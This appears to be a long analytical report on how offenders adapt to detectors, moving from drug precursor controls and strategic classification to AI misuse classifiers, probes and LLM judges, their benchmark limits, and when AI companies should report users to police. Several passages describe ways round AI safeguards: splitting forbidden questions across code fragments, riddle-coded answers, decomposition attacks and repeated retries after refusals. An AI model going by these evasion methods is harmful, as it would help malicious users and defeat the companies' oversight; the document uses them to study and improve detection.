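In mid-1995, the US government shut down large suppliers whose chemicals were reaching methamphetamine producers. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured what happened to the drug's price, purity and use, mainly with data from California. Hospital admissions involving heroin, cocaine and marijuana didn't change at the same time, so a general change in drug use or hospital record-keeping is unlikely to explain any changes they measured for methamphetamine.

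The later study, by Dobkin and colleagues, examined the limits on cold medicines. Thirty-five states introduced these limits at different times, so the researchers could compare states month by month from 2002, using the same difference-in-differences method as the Italian bank study. Most of these states required shops to keep the medicines out of customers' reach and ask for identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers.

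| | Supplier closures, 1995 | Limits on pharmacy sales, 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | not measured directly | 36% fewer laboratories, about 26% less capacity |
| Price | tripled | no clear change |
| Purity | fell from 90% to 20% | rose slightly, if it changed at all |
| Use | hospital admissions down 50%, treatment admissions down 35% | no clear change in positive drug tests |
| Drug arrests | felony methamphetamine arrests down 50% | no clear change |
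| Recovery | price within 4 months, most other measures nearly recovered within 18 | laboratories still far below their earlier level in 2007 |

The closures had an enormous but brief effect. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially, even when the effect was at its height. Their study covers a single event, so it can't show how long a similar shock would last in another market.

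It is also hard to tell how much of the effect came from the closures, because a federal law tightened controls on the same ingredients in 1995. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviews studies of both. One study attributes a fall in purity of about 68 percentage points across the continental United States to the law, while Dobkin and Nicosia attribute a fall of about 70 points to the closures. These are probably largely the same fall. We can still be fairly confident that cutting off the ingredients disrupted the market.

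The pharmacy limits had the opposite pattern, with a lasting effect on local laboratories and no visible effect on drug users. Police found about 14 laboratories per state each month before the limits, and the limits reduced that by about five. The drop was clearest among small and medium-sized laboratories. The estimated drop for the largest ones was 22%, but it could have been due to chance.

Raw figures make the policy look more successful than it probably was. WAMC reported that laboratory seizures fell 55% in Missouri and 88% in Nebraska. But Dobkin and colleagues found that the national decline began before most of the limits took effect, so they attribute only part of the decline to the limits.

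Buyers could apparently get the drug elsewhere. The Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that smaller domestic laboratories supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, and imports, probably from Mexico, supplied most of the rest. If the limits cut those laboratories' output by a quarter, they removed about 9% of the national supply, which importers could replace fairly easily.

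A study by Freylejer and Orr (2023), which Giommoni and colleagues summarise, estimated how much imports replaced domestic production. The controls more than doubled the cost of producing the drug in the United States. In the areas farthest from the Mexican border, imports rose from about 40% of the market to 60–75%. This switch to imports reduced the controls' effect on prices by an estimated 62–83%.

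The drug tests could have missed a fall in consumption among people who kept using methamphetamine, because they show whether someone has used it in the past few days but give little indication of how much. The price data are more convincing. Dobkin and colleagues estimated price changes of less than $3 per gram in either direction, against an average of $49, and a serious shortage should have raised prices by more.

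The limits still did some good by reducing the number of methamphetamine laboratories, which catch fire and leave toxic waste in homes. But the policy failed if the goal was to reduce drug use.

### Why some controls last longer

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 precursor controls and judged 14 of the controls effective. The ineffective ones mostly covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers or left other sources open.

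Effective controls on methamphetamine typically worked for four months to two years. A 1989 American law disrupted the heroin market for two to five years. The effects of a 2006 rule on a chemical used to make cocaine lasted at least seven years. The reviewers think controls on methamphetamine wore off sooner because its producers can change their ingredients and move their laboratories, while heroin and cocaine producers have fewer substitutes and can't easily relocate.

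This is plausible, but the evidence for the longest effects is thin. Only four of the 26 studies looked at heroin or cocaine, and the same small group of researchers wrote most of them. The reviewers call for confirmation from other countries. For example, if the cocaine rule worked as well as it seems to have, other countries that import cocaine from South America should have seen similar shortages.

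### Chemicals outside the lists

European producers of synthetic drugs have gone further than their American counterparts and now use chemicals designed to avoid the law. These "designer precursors", which first appeared around 2010, are chemically similar to controlled substances and have no known lawful use outside research. In 2023, they made up about 90% of the 142.5 tonnes of key precursors that EU authorities seized, according to the European Commission.

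The history of one amphetamine ingredient illustrates the cycle. After the EU controlled the original chemical, producers switched to a substitute. The EU listed that substitute in late 2013, and seizures of it fell sharply. By 2018 a second substitute had appeared, and traffickers moved on to a third before the EU listed the second. The EU listed both in 2020, and seizures of them fell, but new substitutes were already emerging. The European Commission found in its 2020 evaluation that listing a chemical takes 12 to 15 months, which is often longer than criminals need to develop the next one.

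EU law also lets authorities act against chemicals that aren't on any list. To block an import, they need "sufficient evidence" that someone intends to make drugs with the chemical. Most member states don't or can't use this power, mainly because it is unclear what evidence is sufficient. When traffickers switch to unlisted chemicals, authorities therefore have to go back to judging intent rather than checking a list.

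But designer precursors also have a disadvantage for traffickers. Unlike solvents, which thousands of honest companies buy, they exist only to get round drug laws, so hardly anyone has an innocent reason to buy them. Once officials recognise such a chemical, the base rate of criminal intent among its buyers is close to 100%. The proposed EU law would use this by banning whole groups of related chemicals, with exceptions for lawful users who notify the authorities. In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2025), the European Commission expects trafficking to fall substantially, but only for about two years, judging by earlier measures.

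An old control can still be useful after offenders have found a way round it. Even if it seems to catch nobody, it may be forcing them to use a more expensive method. The Commission's 2020 evaluation warned that producers would go back to the original chemicals as soon as authorities relaxed the rules. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, reports that traffickers in some countries also seem to have returned to older ingredients after 2022, by which time some of the newer ones had come under international control.

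### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) describes it as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a rule for classifying people. Contestant learns about the rule and may change some of the features the rule measures, which takes money or effort. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, and Contestant wants a favourable result.

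Let *x* be Contestant's original features, *x′* the changed ones, *c* the cost of the change and *v* the value of a favourable result. If the change would turn a refusal into an acceptance, Contestant makes it when

$$c(x, x') < v$$

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple example. Everyone with a score of 50 or more is qualified, so without manipulation Jury would accept scores from 50. Suppose people can inflate their scores by up to two points. Those at 48 and 49 will then inflate theirs to get in. Jury can keep them out by raising the cutoff to 52, but then qualified people at 50 and 51 have to inflate their scores too.

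*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost to people who deserve a favourable result. In bank monitoring, honest customers bear this burden. If a bank lowers its cash deposit limit to catch people who stay just below it, more café owners have to explain their takings.

In these models Jury usually knows what each change costs, which a bank doesn't. *Strategic Classification* proves that even with this knowledge, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case, though it describes efficient methods for some kinds of cost. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that there are types of rule a computer can learn from honest data but not from people who respond to the rule.

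Regularly retraining the detector on new cases doesn't always work either. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) shows that a standard learning method can cycle between rules and make an unlimited number of mistakes, even when a perfect rule exists. Each correction changes how people behave, which makes the next correction wrong. This happens even though the learner in the model finds out after every decision whether it was right, which banks and AI companies rarely do.

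### When adapting costs too much

A rule fails when it measures something that offenders can easily change without giving up the crime. Buying two packages in each of five shops takes an afternoon and yields as much medicine as buying ten in one shop. A rule is more robust when it measures something the crime requires. For example, someone who wants a large quantity of a drug ingredient can hide how much they are buying, but they still have to obtain that quantity.

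When people change the feature a rule measures in order to look better, they sometimes also improve the trait the rule is meant to detect. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies such cases. For example, a student can raise a test score by learning the subject. Similarly, a plotter who buys a weaker chemical to avoid suspicion ends up with a less dangerous one.

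The cost of adapting can also deter people from committing the crime. In an invented example, a crime earns $10,000, and an offender who is flagged can expect to lose $20,000. An offender who doesn't adapt has a 90% chance of being flagged, so the expected loss is $18,000 and the crime isn't worth committing. Adapting lowers the chance to 20% and the expected loss to $4,000, so the crime is worth committing only if adapting costs less than $6,000.

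If adapting costs $1,000, the offender will adapt and expect to make $5,000, but if it costs $7,000, the offender will give up. In the second case, the detector prevents the crime even though it would catch only one in five of the offenders who adapted. It would look useless to anyone who judged it by its alerts, because the people it deterred would never trigger one.

In the methamphetamine studies, many small producers stopped when cold medicines became harder to buy, probably because finding another source was too much trouble. Importers had other sources and expanded, so drug users hardly had to adapt. Deterring an individual therefore doesn't always reduce the harm, since someone else may take over the business. A lone attacker has no competitor waiting to take over, so deterrence may work better against attacks than against a profitable trade. But an attacker may also accept risks and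 difficulties that would deter someone who only wanted money.

### The million accounts again

If five of the ten offenders in the million-account example adapt, and recall for those five falls to 20%, overall recall drops from 90% to 55%. On average, the detector flags 4.5 of the five who didn't adapt and one of the five who did.

| Offenders who adapt | Recall | True alerts, on average | False alerts | Precision |
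|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.89% |
| Half | 55% | 5.5 | about 1,000 | 0.55% |
| All | 20% | 2 | about 1,000 | 0.20% |

The reviewers would hardly notice the change, because their queue would shrink only from about 1,009 alerts to about 1,005, and chance alone could easily change the number of false alerts by 30 from one period to the next. Nearly all the alerts would still be false. A company that tracks only the number of alerts could lose more than a third of its true ones without knowing it.

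Lowering the detector's threshold might bring recall back to 90%, but it would also produce more false alerts. If the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, there would be about 10,000 false alerts and precision would fall to 0.09%.

Precision can also mislead in the other direction, because innocent people adapt too. A crime writer who keeps triggering a detector may learn to phrase questions differently. If such changes removed half of the false alerts while half of the offenders adapted, precision would rise to about 1.1%. The detector would seem to have improved, although its recall had fallen to 55%.

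### What past cases leave out

A company that tests its detector on offenders it has already caught can overestimate recall, as a bank can when it tests a model on past reports. Adaptation makes this worse, because offenders who were caught are less likely to have adapted.

Suppose there were 100 offenders, half of whom had adapted. With the same detection rates, the company caught 45 of the 50 who hadn't adapted but only 10 of the 50 who had. It tests a new detector that has the same recall for each group but makes its mistakes independently of the old one. The new detector finds about 42 of the 55 known offenders, which suggests a recall of 77%, but its recall for all 100 is 55%.

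Drug researchers also have reliable data only on the illegal activity that authorities have uncovered, as the European Commission notes. Dobkin and colleagues had to count the laboratories that police found, which are an unknown share of the total. Their estimate is accurate only if the chance of finding a laboratory stayed the same. The limits may have raised that chance, because some police forces visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks. If half of all laboratories had closed while the chance of finding each remaining one rose by a tenth, the number found would have fallen by only 45%.

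Adaptation can distort such counts much more. According to UNODC, the number of methamphetamine laboratories that authorities dismantled worldwide fell by 94% between 2014 and 2024, and the quantity of precursors they intercepted fell by 85%, yet seizures of the drug tripled. Production had shifted to larger sites and to countries with weaker controls, and authorities had also narrowed their definition of a laboratory. Anyone who looked only at the number of laboratories would have thought that production had collapsed.

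A stable total can hide adaptation too. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from the University of Virginia, found that the volume of precursor shipments to Mexico had been broadly stable since 2020, but the routes, the sending companies and the types of chemical had all changed. A detector trained on the senders and routes of 2020 would now target the wrong ones.

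### Silent alerts and visible refusals

Offenders adapt faster when they can see what a detector has noticed. Banks aren't allowed to tell customers about a suspicious activity report, so a launderer whose payments go through doesn't know whether the bank has filed one. The launderer can't easily work out which payment caused the suspicion, and may go on producing evidence for months. A delayed payment or closed account does hint at suspicion, but these signals come late and have many other possible causes.

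A customer notices when a seller refuses a sale but may not find out that the seller also told the police. Someone who wants to learn what makes sellers suspicious has to visit more shops and risk another report each time.

When a chatbot refuses a message, the user learns at once that the message was unacceptable and can try again within seconds, with almost no effort. People have repeatedly circumvented the safeguards of AI systems. If a safeguard wrongly lets through 5% of a malicious user's attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts probably aren't independent, since a system that refuses one request is likely to refuse similar ones, but the 5% error rate still understates a persistent user's chance of success.

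Persistent users also leave evidence, because nineteen refusals in one account are more suspicious than one. A company can pass such an account to a human reviewer without telling the user, who then learns what the chatbot won't answer but not what triggers a review. This works less well if the same classifier triggers both refusals and reviews, because users who learn to avoid refusals will also avoid reviews. A ban is as visible to the user as a refusal, and a banned user may come back with a second account. When a refused user leaves, the company can't tell whether that person gave up or went to another provider.

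Making every response silent would be a poor solution, because a chatbot that answered a dangerous question to keep watching the user would give the help the company wanted to prevent. A visible refusal also lets a nurse explain why she is asking about a poison, although a poisoner can give the same explanation.

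## How much does a conversation reveal about what its author intends?

A conversation can include a plain statement of what a person means to do, which a payment can't. But such a statement takes little effort to write, and people who are angry, afraid, curious or writing fiction can use the same words as people who are planning harm. Tests of current detectors suggest that they are better at recognising dangerous subjects and familiar phrasing than at telling why someone is asking.

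### Words, payments and purchases

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm going to burn my landlord's house down." The user may be planning arson, but may also be furious about an eviction, drafting a scene for a novel, testing how the chatbot reacts or repeating a neighbour's threat.

Many more innocent people type threats than buy restricted chemicals. A purchase costs money and can give the buyer something the crime requires, whatever story they tell, while typing a threat brings no one closer to carrying it out. Suppose half of all would-be arsonists type a threat to start a fire at some point, and so does one in 2,000 other users. Would-be arsonists are then 1,000 times as likely as other users to type one (a likelihood ratio of 1,000). If one user in 100,000 is a would-be arsonist, about 1% of the people who type such a threat are would-be arsonists.

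Someone who intends harm can easily avoid saying so. A launderer still has to move the money, even if he disguises the payment, but a careful arsonist can ask an AI only what a firefighter or a thriller writer would ask. Explicit statements of intent therefore mainly expose people who are careless, impulsive or looking for help.

A named target, a date and a method make a threat more credible, but a novelist writing a crime scene also needs all three. These details aren't independent signs of a real plan, so once a user is writing such a scene, each further detail adds little evidence of one. Similarly, a buyer's inexperience can account for both not knowing a product and struggling to explain the purchase.

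Police officers and psychologists who assess threats can often settle such questions from other sources. They may be able to look up earlier convictions and calls to the same address, obtain medical information, talk to relatives and find out whether the person has a weapon. An AI company usually has only the messages, some account details and perhaps earlier conversations, and it may not know the user's real name. The chatbot can ask what the user means, as a shop assistant can, but it can't check the answer.

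The company has one advantage over a bank, because it may hold months of a person's thoughts in their own words. If the angry tenant spends the next week asking about eviction law, the threat looks like a figure of speech, but it looks much worse if the tenant keeps asking when the landlord is asleep.

### From one message to a whole account

Judging each message separately is the simplest approach, but people can evade it by splitting up a request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways testers defeated Anthropic's earlier safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some hid pieces of a forbidden question in separate parts of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble them. Others had the model answer in riddles or code words, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see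 the question.

Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt together with the model's answer as it appears. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in about 226,000 against the new one. The rate per attempt fell by about half, but two weaknesses are too few for a precise comparison.

A user can also split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this a decomposition attack. A detector has to retain the earlier requests to identify it.

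Some evidence appears only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes a model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% where the danger was to other people and by 39% for suicide and self-harm.

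Those tests measured how ChatGPT responds once a danger exists, not how often a summary makes it suspicious of a harmless user. OpenAI found that ordinary conversations were about as good with the summaries as without them, but that doesn't tell us the false positive rate. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which can affect later conversations.

### Classifiers, probes and judges

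Companies use three main techniques to judge this text. One is to train a classifier on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Anthropic does this by fine-tuning language models on artificial examples, which it generates from written rules about what to allow and block.

Another technique is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model the user is talking to. As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies these numbers by weights it has learned and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

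$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here *h*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, *w* for the learned weights, *b* for a constant and *σ* for the function that converts the total into a score. Because the model has already computed the activations, running a probe takes almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single alarming word is less likely to trigger a flag.

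The third technique is to ask a general language model whether a message is harmful. This worked surprisingly well in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. With a simple instruction, GPT-4 caught 87% of openly harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. NeMo, the best of the specialised products in the test, caught 80% and wrongly flagged 19%. The test used old models and single messages, but the result suggests that a broad understanding of language helps a detector.

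Running a second large model on everything is expensive, so companies combine techniques. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe screens all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a similar combination at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

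All of these systems mostly learn whether a text breaks a company's content rules. That is enough to refuse a request for information that would be dangerous for anyone to have, much as a shop can refuse to sell a banned chemical without judging the customer, but not enough to conclude that the person asking is dangerous.

### Do probes recognise harm or just its vocabulary?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes detect harm at all. They trained each probe on an open model from one of three families, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

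The probes failed on prompts from other sources. They caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two new collections and wrongly flagged 5–21% of the harmless prompts in a third. On familiar data, a method that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, which suggested that the probes might also be relying on surface features.

To check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the same prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them as harmless. They had apparently learned to treat a certain way of giving instructions as a sign of danger. They had also learned to react to alarming words, and flagged 40–80% of innocent questions such as "How to kill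 a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

This is strong evidence that doing well on familiar data is not enough reason to trust a probe. It is weaker evidence about the probes that companies use, which learn from more varied examples, including innocent questions that resemble attacks. The test also did not involve real malicious users. Researchers wrote or collected the harmful prompts, and nobody knows whether the people who wrote them wanted to hurt anyone.

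David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used a test closer to real conditions. They had 13 collections of prompts, nine of which contained attacks, and always tested a probe on a collection left out of its training data. They also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message to classify it as malicious or benign, then read the model's activations at the end of that instruction.

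With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, recall varied enormously:

| Collection of attacks | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 94.4% | 77.3% | 83.7% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 44.8% | 47.2% | 62.0% |
| WildJailbreak, attempts to get round safeguards | 42.7% | 19.3% | 35.3% |
| Mosscap, prompt injection and leaks | 31.6% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
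| Average of all nine collections | 50.5% | 34.7% | 42.0% |

The added instruction raised average recall, which was 31% for Llama, 30% for Qwen and 18% for Gemma without it. But with Qwen, the probe flagged attacks from Mosscap less often than harmless prompts, so an alert in that case would have been weak evidence that the prompt was harmless. A company that tested its detector only on AdvBench would have badly overestimated how well it worked.

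Asking the model to sort messages into meaningless classes A and B improved the overall ranking of harmful prompts above harmless ones about as much as naming the real classes. Naming the real classes did help with Llama and Gemma when the probe was allowed few false alerts. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes recognise true harmfulness, and many of the attacks in their data are attempts to manipulate a model, which curious people also make. The recall figures therefore measure how well the probes detect certain kinds of text, not how well they detect people with bad intentions.

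### Knowing what the words are aimed at

A detector can correctly label the content of a message but misjudge what the user is doing with it. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) looked for users who insulted, threatened or pressured a chatbot. They compared a list of phrases with OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels toxic content, on 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from a website where people compare chatbots.

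The two detectors mostly flagged different messages. The moderation tool labeled only 10% of the messages flagged by the phrase list as harassment or hate. Zeng and colleagues then had a language model check 223 messages that only the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate. Only 18 (8.1%) were aimed at the chatbot. Many of the others asked it to write something offensive, such as a racist joke. Of the messages that both detectors flagged, 35% were aimed at the chatbot.

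The moderation tool's makers designed it to find toxic content, whoever the target is, so the 8.1% doesn't mean that it was wrong 92% of the time at that task. The figure does show what can happen when a company uses a content detector to draw conclusions about people. Someone who requests a racist joke and someone who threatens a neighbour may both trigger a harassment label. The study can't show how many of these users were dangerous offline, and people who come to test chatbots aren't typical users.

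Attempts to get around safeguards came mostly in the first message, while insults and threats increased as a conversation went on. Some hostile language therefore probably expresses frustration with the chatbot, and a detector that reads only one message can't distinguish this from a plan the user had at the start.

Context about the service can also help. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, point out that analysing a malicious prompt is normal work for a security assistant but not for a travel-booking agent. Their team at Microsoft created 887 test cases for 35 AI agents and had a detector classify each case as legitimate, out of scope, abusive or malicious. They gave the detector either an agent's raw configuration and policies or an organised profile of the agent's purpose, tools and limits, and compared the results.

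The profile raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 45% to 79%. Half of that gain came from recognising innocent requests that an agent wasn't meant to handle, for which the F1 score rose from 8% to 76%. In a separate test on more than 10,000 recorded agent runs, the area under the ROC curve was 0.843 without context, 0.897 with the raw configuration and 0.949 with the profile.

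Better-organised context can make a large difference, but Copty and colleagues added context about the agent rather than the user. An unusual request to a bank's customer service agent stands out because the agent has a narrow purpose, whereas a general chatbot can legitimately discuss poisons, arson and war with anyone. Knowing the chatbot's purpose wouldn't help much with the angry tenant, and the company can't get a reliable profile of the tenant's purpose in the same way.

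It also helps to know what kind of harm to look for. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well language models detect ten kinds of covert manipulation, such as hidden advertising and false claims of expertise, in chatbots' answers rather than users' messages. They created 4,000 test cases, half of them manipulative, and asked each model to look either for one named kind of manipulation or for manipulation in general.

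| Judge | Told what to look for: missed / wrongly flagged | Not told: missed / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 20% / 19% |
| o3 | 22% / 10% | 52% / 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% | 2% / 66% |

Without a description, o3 missed about half of the manipulative answers and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. In this harder test, the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged only 10% of the harmless answers but missed 27% of the manipulative ones, so it flagged answers less readily than GPT-4.1 but was not clearly better.

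A detector that performs well when manipulation is common can be wrong about most of the answers it flags when manipulation is rare. For one kind of manipulation, excessive caution, GPT-4.1 had 99% recall and 82% precision when half of the answers were manipulative. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 22%, so if only 5% of answers were manipulative, precision would be about 19%. The same arithmetic applies to malicious users, but these error rates don't, because detecting a user's hidden plan is a different task from detecting a manipulative answer, and the manipulation in this test was deliberately obvious.

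### Why benchmark scores don't carry over to live traffic

Benchmarks contain many harmful examples because researchers couldn't measure recall with only one or two. But this makes some scores meaningless outside the benchmark. Pramod and colleagues decided not to use F1 because it changes with the share of harmful cases. The detector in the million-account example, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, would have an F1 score of 0.95 on a benchmark that is half harmful, but only 0.018 at a base rate of one in 100,000.

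They report recall at a fixed false positive rate instead, which doesn't have this problem. But their limit is 10%, and a detector at that rate would flag nearly 100,000 innocent conversations in every million. The measure can be fair for comparing detectors, but a detector could score well on it and still flag too many innocent conversations to be usable for choosing cases for human review.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI trained a probe on more than a million labelled pieces of conversations between users and AI agents. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces in the test data, with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate set. A language model that read the text caught 72.7% at the same setting.

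Suppose a service has a million conversations, 10 of them malicious, and that these rates apply to whole conversations. The probe would catch about nine of the malicious ones and flag about 50,000 innocent ones. Only one alert in about 5,400 would be right. The language model would be right about once in 6,900 alerts, so its much lower recall makes little difference to precision. The same calculation for other results gives:

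| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if half are harmful | Precision at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues, probe | 93.1% | 5% | 95% | 0.019% |
| Alfano and colleagues, language model | 72.7% | 5% | 94% | 0.015% |
| David and Fomin, Llama, average | 50.5% | 1% | 98% | 0.05% |
| Kramár and colleagues, best probe on ordinary prompts | 90.3% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.9% |

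The calculation probably overstates how often Reflection's probe would raise false alerts. Alfano and colleagues chose difficult harmless conversations, and the probe would probably flag fewer than 5% of ordinary ones. They also intended the probe to interrupt harmful help, not to identify criminals. In a replay of attacks on their model, blocking every attack the probe flagged reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. A false alert that makes a chatbot briefly more careful does far less damage than one that leads to an investigation.

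In other ways the benchmark is easier than real life. A language model labelled the pieces by working through a series of questions about Reflection's policy. The test excluded any piece the model remained uncertain about, so it left out many of the ambiguous cases that a real reviewer would struggle with most. Much of the data also came from AI systems playing attackers, and real attackers may write differently.

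None of the studies in this section tests a detector on people who later turned out to have planned a crime. Their harmful examples come from researchers, hired testers, AI systems or users of unknown intent. Measured recall could therefore be much higher or lower than the share of real plotters that a detector would flag. Some real plotters state their plans more openly than any test prompt, while others never mention them.

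### What Anthropic and Google publish

The most useful published figures come from a trial in which Anthropic's newer system scored live conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside the normal service, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that it flagged 0.05% of queries, against 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. In their own comparison, a later version of the old system flagged 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement came either before the new design or from a difference in measurement.

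These rates include correct flags as well as wrong ones, so they aren't false positive rates, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the flagged queries were dangerous. But a flag rate does limit how high precision can be for a given number of malicious queries. If the system flags 500 queries in a million and 10 of the million are malicious, precision can't exceed 2%, even if the system catches all 10. With 100 malicious queries, the limit would be 20%.

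The average rate of wrongful flags can also be low while the rate for particular groups is high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the earlier system, reports that the system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam collection and 26% of those from an expert-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. Still, the system might have repeatedly refused a professional chemist's questions while hardly any other user noticed it.

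Google's figures show the same pattern for computer security. Kramár and colleagues tested several probes and language models on ordinary coding prompts from a Google service and on innocent security questions that experts had written or selected to resemble attacks:

| Detector | Wrongly flagged, ordinary prompts | Wrongly flagged, security questions | Missed, short direct attacks | Missed, attacks over several messages |
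|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe designed with AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 32.1% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% |

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses AI to improve computer programs. On ordinary prompts and direct attacks, the probe it helped to design performs almost exactly like the detector in the million-account example. If 1% of a million prompts were innocent security questions, the probe would wrongly flag about 540 of them and about 990 of the other prompts. The security questions would therefore produce about a third of the false alerts.

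Google used this research to deploy probes in Gemini, but these are test results, not error rates from the live service. The percentages also suggest that the tests included only about 150 innocent security questions, too few to distinguish a 5% rate from a 7% rate.

Because attacks are rare, the researchers set the thresholds by treating a rise of one percentage point in false alerts on ordinary prompts as equal to a rise of ten points in missed attacks. With 10 attacks in a million prompts, this means accepting about 10,000 false alerts to catch one more attack. That may be reasonable if an alert only sends the prompt to a second model, but it would be unworkable if a human had to investigate every alert.

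### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI has published estimates of how common some sensitive conversations are, but not the false positive rates of the tools behind them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures for October 2025:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
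| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The categories also overlap, because one person can show several signs. The post gives no estimate for intent to hurt other people.

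OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers considerably. Suppose a tool with 90% recall flags 1,500 of a million users. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, about 500 of those flags are wrong, and the true number of users with the sign is about 1,100. If the rate is 0.1%, about 1,000 flags are wrong, which roughly halves the estimate to 560. An intention to harm others is probably rarer than suicidal thinking, so an estimate of it would be even more sensitive to such errors.

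In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and accepts some false positives to get useful recall. This makes sense when a flag leads to a kinder answer or a crisis line number, which do little harm to someone who didn't need them.

More careful human labelling would improve these estimates, but only up to a point. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time. A user's state of mind is probably harder to judge from text than the desirability of an answer. Reviewers who disagree on roughly one case in four can't confirm, from the conversations alone, a false positive rate as low as the 9 in a million needed in the million-account example.

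## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

If an AI company refers a user to the police, officers may question or arrest someone who was only angry or writing fiction, but if it doesn't, people may die. The company must decide how strong a suspicion warrants a referral, using detectors that recognise dangerous topics better than dangerous people. OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referrals since June 2025, when it decided not to report a user who later killed eight people, and some critics want the law to require such reports. Banks' experience suggests that a duty to report could help if companies now report too little, but that very heavy penalties for failing to report would leave the police with too many weak suspicions to check.

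### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Staff reviewed whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police, then banned the account without reporting her. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for telling the police at the time (O'Leary, 2026).

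On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account. She had evaded the company's system for spotting banned users who come back, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

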